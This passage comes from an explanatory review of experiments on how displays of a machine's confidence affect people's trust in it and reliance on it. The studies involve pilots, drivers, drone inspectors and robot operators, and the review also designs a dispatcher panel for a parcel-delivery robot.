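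A natural scale may not change what people do. A doctoral dissertation on decision aids compared several displays of the aid's confidence and found that the type of display had no effect on trust, measured by either ratings or behaviour. The displays did no better than no display at all, so participants may not have been using the confidence information, which would explain why its appearance made no difference. The two findings are compatible because one study tested which marking people understood and the other tested whether a display changed their trust.

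The form of a display can also affect how much effort it takes to monitor. Kunze's thesis compared a display behind the steering wheel, which showed a heartbeat and a number, with a light strip on the centre console combined with a vibrating seat. Drivers did a search task on a tablet while the simulated car drove itself. They looked at the light strip less often than at the heartbeat, found it less effort to monitor, and noticed sooner when uncertainty rose. The benefits for trust and takeovers remained. The light and vibration came together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Drivers did not complete significantly more of the search task with the light and vibration, possibly because the light distracted them when it first came on.

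Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, compared words, a warning sign, a sound and a cartoon. In their online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect a road for potholes. At each stop, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or check the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather. When a thunderstorm began, this fell to 50 percent, while people's own accuracy in the storm was about 86 percent. People who kept using the automatic inspection saw or heard one of four cues, except for a control group that had none. This is how often each group checked the pictures themselves:

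| Cue | Good weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Words: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% |

The verbal cue worked best, and it was the only one that led to significantly more manual checks in the storm than having no cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the drone and the thunder may have drowned out the tone. They also point out that only the verbal cue mentioned the user's choice. The experiment therefore compared different messages as well as different forms. Users could tell from the verbal cue what to reconsider, but a red sign next to the button for automatic inspection could mean many things.

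The people with the verbal cue were right in 72 percent of their storm inspections, compared with 60 percent in the group without a cue. The gap is about what one would expect from their choices. If someone checks 63 percent of the pictures with 86 percent accuracy and leaves the rest to a coin toss, the overall accuracy should be

0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50 ≈ 0.73

With 22 percent manual checks, it should be 0.58. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the analysis used only six storm inspections per person, so it could easily have missed a real difference. On a related measure, telling roads with potholes from roads without them, people did significantly better with the verbal cue.

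### Continuous or only when needed

In Okamura and Yamada's study, a gauge in the corner of the screen showed all participants, throughout the task, how reliable the automatic inspection was. The reading dropped when the storm began, but the group without a cue did not significantly change its behaviour. This suggests that a continuous display can be correct and visible but have little effect.

Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that earlier studies had found continuous displays effective. They suggest that people in the group without a cue noticed the gauge but lacked time to learn what it meant for the drone's performance. A dispatcher who used the same gauge every day might learn it.

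Their method shows a cue only when the user seems to overtrust the machine. Since software can't measure trust directly, it infers trust from two comparisons:

1. If a person chooses the automatic inspection, they presumably expect it to do better than they would.
2. If the person's actual accuracy is higher than the machine's, this expectation is wrong.

When both hold, the software counts the choice as overtrust. It shows a cue if the user also overtrusted in at least one of the previous two choices, so a single lapse does not trigger one. The rule excludes overtrust that does not affect the decision. For example, someone who thinks the drone is 99 percent accurate when it is 90 percent accurate gets no cue, because the drone is still the better choice.

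The software needs to know how good the person is at the task, which Okamura and Yamada suggest measuring in practice runs. They also recognise that people may use automation to save time or effort, even when they know they could do better themselves, so they multiply the person's accuracy by a factor γ, which is below 1 if the person would rather do something else. For example, if the person's accuracy is 75 percent and γ is 0.6, the adjusted accuracy is 45 percent, and the software would accept a machine that is right half the time. This seems reasonable for potholes, but not for a street crossing, where a busy dispatcher most needs the warning.

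The experiment shows that a pointed verbal warning can work when a gauge has not, but it does not isolate the effect of timing. No group saw the warning all the time, or at moments unrelated to the group's choices, so the same warning might have worked just as well if it had appeared once when the storm began. The cues also came right after the user pressed the button, so they could affect only later choices. A dispatcher should get the warning before the robot enters the road.

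A simpler rule is to alert people whenever the machine's competence changes enough to affect a decision. This doesn't require an estimate of the person's trust or skill, but it would interrupt people who have already noticed the problem. The two approaches work well together. A quiet display can show the current state at all times, an alert can mark an important change, and a stronger message can follow if the person carries on as before.

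### A panel for the parcel robot

These findings suggest a panel for a dispatcher whose robot is about to enter an office building to reach a recipient in room 12. The robot relies on satellites for its position, and the dispatcher can steer it remotely using its camera.

| Element | On the street | Inside the door |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "Likely to arrive by 10:00" | "Unlikely to reach room 12 without help" |
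| Position | Blue: "Good enough to find the building" | Red: "Unreliable: satellite signals blocked" |
| Route | Blue: "Clear" | Grey: "Needs a reliable position" |
| Wheels and brakes | Blue: "Normal" | Blue: "Normal" |
| Map | A dot at the robot's position | A dashed circle around the last reliable position, with the time |
| Choices | Hidden | "Steer by camera", "Ask recipient to come down", "Wait" |
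| Alert | None | A short tone and a message that stays until the dispatcher responds |

The forecast is at the top because the dispatcher's main decision is about the delivery. If the forecast is good, the dispatcher may not need to read further. The forecast is in words because a figure such as 87 percent would suggest more precision than most forecasts have. The dispatcher could still open the figure and the number of runs it is based on.

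The three rows below it follow the stages of the 2015 panel. Their positions are fixed, so the dispatcher can find the changed row without reading all of them. Blue and red follow the scale that people sorted most consistently, and the words give the same information to anyone who can't tell the colours apart. Each row shows a colour even when all is well, so a blank row means the panel has lost contact with that part.

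The route row is grey to show that the planner depends on other parts. The planner has not failed, so red could lead the dispatcher to report a software fault. Blue would be worse, because it would suggest that the robot can still follow its route safely. The wheels stay blue because they make steering by camera possible.

The position row compares the protection level with the alert limit for the current task. This limit is much tighter for finding the door than for finding the building, so the row should change as soon as the robot starts looking for the door, even if the satellite signals are as good as before.

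The map itself changes when the position is doubtful, because a normal-looking map misled the officers of the *Royal Majesty*. A dispatcher who looks only at the map should still see that the position is doubtful. Kunze and colleagues (2018) also cite military research in which people relied on a system more appropriately when its reliability appeared together with the data it described.

The choices appear only when the dispatcher needs them, and each one is a possible next step. This design follows from the success of the verbal cue, which drew attention to the decision itself. If the wheels were slipping, the panel would remove "Steer by camera" or put a warning next to it.

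The alert uses sound because the dispatcher may be looking at another robot, and it leaves a message because a tone is easy to miss. The building is on the map, so the alert can come early. A robot travelling at one metre per second could give 30 seconds' notice from 30 metres away. If the dispatcher tells the robot to continue on its own, the panel can display "The robot may not find its way inside". If nobody answers the alert, the robot should stop by itself.

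The panel depends on the robot detecting that its position is wrong. If two reflected signals agreed on a false position, the position row would stay blue. Adding "checked against wheel sensors" would at least show the dispatcher what the blue is based on. Nobody has tested this combination of elements. The designer would need to test it with dispatchers supervising as many robots as they would at work, because a panel that is easy to read for one robot may be overwhelming for ten.

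### Standard signals for a robot's limits

A dispatcher who learned this panel would have to start again with another company's robots if red meant something different there. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (October 2026), Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues propose a shared set of signals for what robots can and can't do, standardised like traffic signals. They argue that each robot maker now invents its own, so people have to relearn how much to trust every machine. They also recommend first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised.

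The proposal does not specify the signals, and agreeing on their meaning would be harder than agreeing on their colours. Every driver has to stop at a red traffic light, but there is no such fixed response to a low confidence score. One maker might turn its position signal red when the error could exceed 3 metres, and another when it could exceed 25. It would probably be easier to standardise a few states that call for different responses, such as "working", "cannot check itself", "outside its limits" and "needs a person now". Each maker would still have to publish its criteria for "working".

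Shared signals could be especially useful to people who never see the dispatcher's panel. Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to be understandable to bystanders as well as users. A visitor who finds the parcel robot standing in the lobby can't tell whether it is waiting for the lift, has lost its position or is about to move. A light and a short sentence on the robot could show them whether to walk past, keep clear or call someone.

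## Experiments on displays and trust

Researchers usually test whether a confidence display helps by giving it to one group of people and withholding it from another. They then compare how the groups use the machine, how well the task goes and how much trust people report, and these measures often give conflicting results.

### Pilots flying in ice

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence, which changed from case to case.

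The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The last result is direct evidence of better calibration, because it compares what pilots believed about the aid with how it performed. The comparison was fairly demanding because the other group had a reliability figure.

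However, pilots often reported that they rejected the aid's advice whenever its confidence was low, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a later experiment that discusses this one. The aid was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 percent of the time when it was low, so these pilots rejected some good advice. It was still a good rule. Suppose a pilot has two options, one of which is right, and the aid has high confidence in half of the cases:

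- following the aid every time: (0.89 + 0.25) / 2 = 57 percent right
- rejecting its advice when confidence is low: (0.89 + 0.75) / 2 = 82 percent right

The rule worked because low-confidence advice was probably wrong. Many machines are right more often than not even when their confidence is low, and for them the same rule would do harm.

### When low-confidence advice is usually right

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested an aid of this kind. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. The aid recommended one and was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the students also saw the aid's confidence rating, either "highly confident" (90 percent) or "somewhat confident" (60 percent).

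Confidence information had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did use it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of both its good and its bad advice, but were no better at telling the two apart.

Part of the explanation is that both levels of confidence favoured the same choice. Someone with no other information should follow even advice that is 60 percent likely to be right, so knowing the confidence can help only people who have a useful judgement of their own. A student who would be right 75 percent of the time unaided could follow the aid when it was highly confident and their own judgement otherwise, and would then be right in (0.90 + 0.75) / 2, or about 83 percent, of missions. But this requires people to know how good they are and to switch completely between the aid's advice and their own judgement, whereas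 the students only became somewhat more sceptical.

People may also match their behaviour to the confidence figure when they would do better to treat it as a reason to choose one way or the other. In Spain and Bliss (2009), *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether they contained an enemy target. An aid gave a 75, 50 or 25 percent chance that there was one, and these figures were correct. These are the results for the clearer images:

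| Aid's confidence in a target | How often people reported one | False alarms when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% |

The averages imply that people were right about 70 percent of the time at both the highest and lowest confidence levels, even though the close match between the first two columns looks like excellent calibration. They would have been right 75 percent of the time by always reporting a target at 75 percent and never at 25 percent. Calibrated trust therefore doesn't mean people should rely on a machine in proportion to its confidence.

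Spain and Bliss compare the rise in false alarms to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of thinking. Some rise is reasonable, because people who report more targets when targets are more likely will also make more false alarms. A clearer sign of bias is that the aid's description affected how many targets people reported. With poorer images and 50 percent confidence, people reported 15.7 targets in 24 images if they believed the aid was advanced, and 12.8 if they believed it was obsolete. The confidence figures were equally accurate in both groups.

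### Airline pilots choosing where to land

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016), 12 airline pilots at a simulated ground station diverted aircraft to other airports under time pressure. A planner recommended an airport for each aircraft. In one set of scenarios, it gave only the recommendation and basic facts. In a second set, it also gave the probability of landing at the first attempt, such as 55 percent, and in a third, it explained that probability as well.

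Trust was lowest without the probability and highest with the explanation. The more interesting result is how pilots spent their time. This is how often they looked into other airports:

| Information shown | Low-risk landing | High-risk landing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| With probability | 38% | 76% |
| With probability and explanation | 37% | 78% |

Without the probability, pilots searched as much when the recommended landing was safe as when it was risky, but with it they searched mainly when the landing was risky. This is a good example of trust with high resolution, which an average over all the landings would have hidden. The explanation added almost nothing to this effect.

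However, the pilots' searches were unlikely to succeed, because the researchers had designed the scenarios so that the recommended airport was always the best one by the planner's calculation. Pilots still accepted the recommendation less often when the landing was risky (73 to 86 percent of the time) than when it was safe (79 to 95 percent). Showing the probability did not significantly change how often they accepted recommendations overall.

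The probability worked like an outcome score, but the pilots had no equivalent of a solver quality score to show whether the planner had chosen well. A message such as "55 percent, and every other airport in range is worse" would have been more useful. Similarly, if a robot reports a poor forecast for the best available route, a dispatcher could be unable to tell whether the robot chose well.

### Drivers taking over in snow and fog

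In driving studies, the display usually has to prepare a distracted driver to take over. Three simulator studies found that it can, but their findings on trust differ. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in snow, using a row of seven bars to show how well the car could drive itself. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a symbol of an uncertain face. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, tested 34 drivers in fog, using a heartbeat display that sped up as the car's uncertainty increased.

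| Study | Effect on takeovers | Effect on reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues | Faster, although drivers had looked away from the road for longer | Lower |
| Beller and colleagues | More time left before a collision | Higher |
| Kunze and colleagues | More time left before a collision, and gentler steering | Rose and fell with visibility |

The opposite effects on trust need not contradict each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers without a display rate their trust at 70 out of 100 in all weather, and that a good display moves it to 90 in clear air and 40 in fog. Average trust then rises to 85 if a tenth of the drive is foggy, but falls to 65 if half of it is. The same display would therefore raise trust in one study and lower it in the other. Differences between the displays or the drivers could also explain the results. In either case, average trust alone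 can't show whether a display has improved calibration.

Kunze and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for trust ratings several times during the drive. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes, in visibility that varied between about 90 and 1,000 metres, while drivers did a visual search task on a tablet. The drive ended with about half a minute of thick fog, after which the car prompted the driver to take over, 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

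Drivers who had the heartbeat display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, but drivers without it did not, although they could see the same fog. This result is relevant to Tesla's cameras because it suggests that seeing bad weather is not enough to make drivers doubt the automation.

The display also changed how people drove and where they looked. When the fog came, drivers with the display shifted about 22 percent of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, and they correctly answered more questions about the surrounding traffic. After the takeover request, their smallest time to collision (how long the car would take to hit the obstacle at its current speed) averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 for the other group. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread within them, was 0.77, a fairly large effect. Peak sideways acceleration was a third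 lower with the display.

Neither group reacted significantly faster; both touched the controls a little over two seconds after the request. The benefit probably came from already knowing where the other vehicles were when the request came, which reaction time does not measure.

Drivers who had the display reported significantly more effort, looked at it for about 12 percent of the time before the takeover, and completed fewer search tasks even in clear weather. Many disliked having to check it for changes. Drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study, by contrast, could spend more time on other things, so these drawbacks may depend on the display's design. Kunze's comparison of the heartbeat with a light strip and vibrating seat also suggests this.

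Some drivers with the display may have repeated its message in their trust ratings without trusting the car any more or less. They had learned that a faster heartbeat meant a less certain car, and then had to give their trust as a percentage while looking at a number. The changes in gaze and steering are harder to explain as repetition of the message, which is a good reason to measure behaviour as well as trust.

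### Six rides over three days

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, so they can't show what happens when the display becomes familiar. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ulm University, examined repeated exposure, though only over three days. Fifty people in the United States watched six eight-minute videos at home, one each morning and one each evening. The videos showed a commute through Ulm as if from inside an automated car.

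Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, people and signs that a neural network had detected. Icons above pedestrians showed whether a second network predicted that they would cross. The overlays and icons came from real networks and included their mistakes, such as outlines that didn't fit, flickering icons and wrong predictions. The display gave no uncertainty score, so viewers saw uncertainty mainly through these errors.

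Average trust rose from 3.4 out of 5 on the first day to 3.9 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.9 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3, and people found the car more predictable.

Every participant saw the overlays, so the study can't show that they caused the rise in trust. Six uneventful rides might have raised it without them. The researchers added the overlays to recorded footage, so the overlays had no connection to the driving. If the network missed a pedestrian, the car in the video would still stop. Viewers may have learned that the errors they saw did not matter, which would be dangerous to believe in a car that relied on the same network.

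Jansen and colleagues designed the study for cars in which passengers cannot intervene. They did not measure reliance and had no correct level of trust to compare the ratings with. The rise in ratings is evidence that people got used to the car, but not that their trust became better calibrated.

### Steering a robot around craters

In the robot experiment by Conlon and colleagues, 155 online participants each guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal and chose how much to rely on it. They could let it drive itself, steer it step by step, switch between the two at any time, or abort. Craters ended the task in failure, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could see only the parts of the map that were near the robot or already explored.

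In some tasks the robot gave no forecast. In others it gave one of five, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. Some participants got informed forecasts, which came from 100 simulations of the task, while the rest got forecasts that the software picked at random. Some participants also had a robot that drove well, while others had one that moved at random half of the time.

Teams failed significantly less often with informed forecasts than with none. Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for having a robot that drove well.

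People with a forecast failed less often but also aborted more often, so they did not necessarily complete more deliveries. The payment rules may have encouraged aborting. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each manual step, so they lost as many points by steering for 30 steps as by aborting. Aborting a hopeless task is often sensible, but a dispatcher would want to know how many of the avoided failures became successful deliveries.

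Informed forecasts had little effect on reported trust, with slight increases in ratings of the robot's capability and reliability that were not significant (*p* = 0.06 and 0.25). The robot's driving had a large effect on the same ratings (*d* about 1.0 and 1.1). Conlon and colleagues suggest that people rated how well the robot drove, not how well it assessed itself.

Participants rated their trust after a set of four tasks, so the rating would show only the average if trust rose after a good forecast and fell after a bad one. Their behaviour did follow individual forecasts. They steered more when confidence was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when it was "good" or "very good". The display therefore changed reliance from task to task while average trust stayed about the same, which is desirable if the forecasts were right.

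The evidence is a little weaker than the *p*-values indicate, because the analysis treats the tasks as independent observations. Each participant did about eight tasks, and one person's results are likely to resemble each other. The fall in failures is probably still real, but the rise in trust was not statistically significant even though the analysis overstates certainty.

*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later study in which 21 people worked with a real ground robot. The robot predicted its competence before exploring an area and updated the prediction on the way, while the participants had other tasks to do. This setup is much closer to a dispatcher's job. The project's page gives no results.

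### When the display is wrong

In Conlon and colleagues' experiment, people tended to follow a forecast whether or not it was accurate. When the forecasts were random, they steered robots that could have driven themselves and handed control to robots that were likely to fail. Each set had only a few tasks, so people had little chance to discover that the forecasts were random.

Conlon and colleagues did not test whether random forecasts led to more failures than no forecast, so their work does not show whether a bad display is worse than none. Even the informed forecasts may have been wrong for some participants. The simulations behind them used the robot's normal plan and left out the random moves that half of the robots made, so those robots may have given forecasts suited to a robot that followed the plan.

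In a 2026 driving study, *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts varied how accurately a display showed an automated car's confidence. The 20 drivers made more correct takeover decisions, and trusted the car more, when the displayed confidence matched the car's actual reliability. The result supports testing whether a system's confidence matches its reliability before showing it to users.

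Users may eventually learn to ignore a bad display. This limits the harm but also removes the benefit, and they may then ignore a better display on another robot. A display that is right in ordinary conditions and wrong in rare ones is more dangerous, because people learn from long experience to believe it. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* came to trust the ship's steady map in this way.

### An image classifier's confidence

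Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, found that showing confidence did not raise trust. Their 74 participants, mostly students, each reviewed 160 images that a neural network had labelled. The network was right about half of them. Half of the images were cropped and blurred, which made the labels harder to check. Participants could keep or replace each label and rated their trust in the network after every image.

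Each person used four versions of the screen, and these are the averages:

| Confidence display | Trust (out of 100) | Labels accepted | Time per image | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 46% | 16.4 s | 7% |
| Coloured label | 45.6 | 45% | 17.1 s | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46% | 18.2 s | 26% |
| Bar graph of the five likeliest labels | 45.3 | 47% | 19.2 s | 50% |

Trust did not differ significantly between displays. The choice of display had a small overall effect on how many labels people accepted, but no two displays differed significantly. People took longest with the bar graph and liked it best, so asking users which display they prefer is a poor way to find out which one helps.

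Ingram and colleagues predicted that confidence information would "improve" trust, by which they meant raise it. But the network was wrong half of the time, so higher trust would not obviously have been an improvement. A better measure is the gap between trust in right labels and trust in wrong ones, which the display did not increase. On clear images that gap was already large (72 to 24), because people could see for themselves whether a label was right. On blurred images it was only 51 to 36, so an informative display had plenty of room to help.

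In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley and colleagues suggest that Ingram and colleagues got their result because they displayed the network's class probabilities, which are often a poor guide to whether a label is right. Warmsley and colleagues compared these probabilities with scores from a second network trained to predict the first one's mistakes. Eight employees of HRL Laboratories, a research company, worked with both versions in a first round, and eight people took part in a second round. The image classifier was 80 percent accurate in both versions.

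Trust was 34 percent higher with the trained scores in the first round and 52 percent higher in the second. The use of the classifier also improved. In the first round, each session had 50 images, of which the classifier got about 10 wrong and 40 right:

| | Class probabilities | Trained scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that people left alone | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Right labels that people replaced needlessly | 9.4 | 4.1 |
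| Final accuracy of person and classifier together | 90% | 95% |

Both kinds of mistake fell by about half. This is much better evidence of calibration than the rise in trust, because people who had only come to trust the classifier more would have replaced fewer correct labels but also kept more wrong ones.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The classifier used its confidence to decide when to ask for help, so the trained scores also changed its behaviour. People saw the request before they decided whether to step in, but they saw the confidence figure only after the team had submitted its label, so the figure could not have affected that decision. A classifier that asks for help at the right moments is a better partner, and people might trust it more even if it never displayed a number.

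The study also had no version in which participants saw no confidence information. It therefore shows that good self-assessment is better than poor self-assessment, whereas Ingram and colleagues tested whether a display is better than none. Other differences between the experiments could matter, including the classifier's accuracy, the blurred images and the participants, who at HRL were 16 engineers and scientists with experience of AI. To settle the question, someone could repeat Ingram and colleagues' task without the requests for help and compare the results when participants see no confidence information, class probabilities or trained scores.

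### Reviews of transparency

Confidence displays are one form of automation transparency, which also includes showing a machine's goals, reasons and expected results. Reviews disagree about how much transparency helps. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed studies in safety-critical fields. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites this review among several that found transparency can help people use automation more accurately, without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

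Transparency may still have an effect, since ten studies of different tasks may have found effects in different directions. One possible reason is that explanations can make people more willing to agree. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, students who saw the aid's calculations accepted more good advice (*d* was 0.57 to 0.70), decided faster and trusted the aid more. But they were no better at rejecting bad advice, even though the calculations contained the errors that made it bad.

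How much such a shift helps depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose that an explanation makes people accept 10 more of every 100 pieces of advice, whether good or bad, and that rejecting advice means choosing the only other option. If 90 percent of the advice is good, people make 9 more right choices and 1 more wrong one in every 100, a net gain of 8. If half of it is good, they gain nothing. A study with a reliable machine would show a benefit and one with an unreliable machine would not, even though the participants in both were no better at spotting errors than before.

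Telling people that their trust is wrong may not solve this. In a similar vehicle task, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* told participants whose trust was inappropriate to slow down and check the display carefully. This did not make them more accurate, but showing them more information about the advice did. Okamura and Yamada's verbal warning did change behaviour, but it pointed to a particular choice, whereas a general instruction to be careful leaves people to work out what to check.

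### Trials from 2026

Recent driving studies have moved from a single confidence score toward showing what the car detects and plans to do. Their results are mixed:

- In *From awareness to intent* (2026), 48 drivers used a simulator that projected cues onto the road scene. Showing what the car had detected did most for their awareness of the traffic, while showing its next manoeuvre did more to calibrate trust. Takeovers improved because awareness did.
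- *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that sharing the car's view of a complex city scene made drivers switch the automation off less often, without slowing their response when they had to take over.
- *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) compared a basic display with an explanatory one in a simulator study of 64 drivers. The explanations did not significantly shorten takeover times, whether or not the takeover was planned.

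The last result resembles the one from the fog experiment, where drivers with the heartbeat display were safer but did not react significantly faster. Reaction time may be the wrong measure of a display's benefit. Fewer disengagements are also ambiguous, because they are an improvement if drivers used to switch off a car that was driving well, but a danger if drivers had good reason to switch it off.

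### How far the results apply

The benefits may not last in ordinary use, since nearly all the experiments took place in simulators or on computer screens, where participants who crash lose a few bonus points at most. People may take more risks there than on a real road, and they may also pay more attention because they know they are being studied. McGuirl and Sarter's results are more convincing than most, at least for aviation, because the study used experienced pilots in a motion simulator.

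Failures were also unrealistically common. Kunze and colleagues' drivers had one in 20 minutes, which the researchers acknowledge is more than a real car would have. These drivers had also just practised emergencies and heard that the automation could fail. A commuter whose car needs help once a year would have much less reason to watch a heartbeat display, and might stop noticing it within weeks. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed changes in such a display after monitoring it for a long time. Longer use could also help, since people need time to learn what a signal means. Three days of videos can't show which effect is stronger.

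The confidence values were often artificial. In the fog experiment, the heartbeat followed visibility exactly, and the only failure came when the heartbeat was fastest. In the vehicle task, the researchers assigned "highly" and "somewhat" confident to the missions at random, in proportions that made the labels correct on average. This is a fair way to study how people respond to good information, but a real car has to estimate its own confidence. Its estimate will sometimes be wrong in fog, or high when there is an obstacle ahead that it has not detected. The benefit in the simulator is therefore closer to the most such a display could achieve than to what drivers should expect.

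Very few experiments have tested displays for separate components. Most showed one score for the whole machine or for one piece of advice, so they can't test users' trust in individual components. Kunze's comparison of one icon with two had no group without a display, and the studies of aircraft displays for ice and damage reported no measure of trust.

A direct test of the 2015 idea would compare dispatchers' behavior and trust with no confidence display, a single score, and a separate score for each part. It would run for several weeks, with real robots, other work for the dispatchers to do, and faults in different parts. The researchers would record dispatchers' trust in each part, what they did about each fault, and how often they intervened when nothing was wrong. The robot would have to miss some of the faults, because a display that was always right in the test would teach dispatchers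 to rely on it more than they should.
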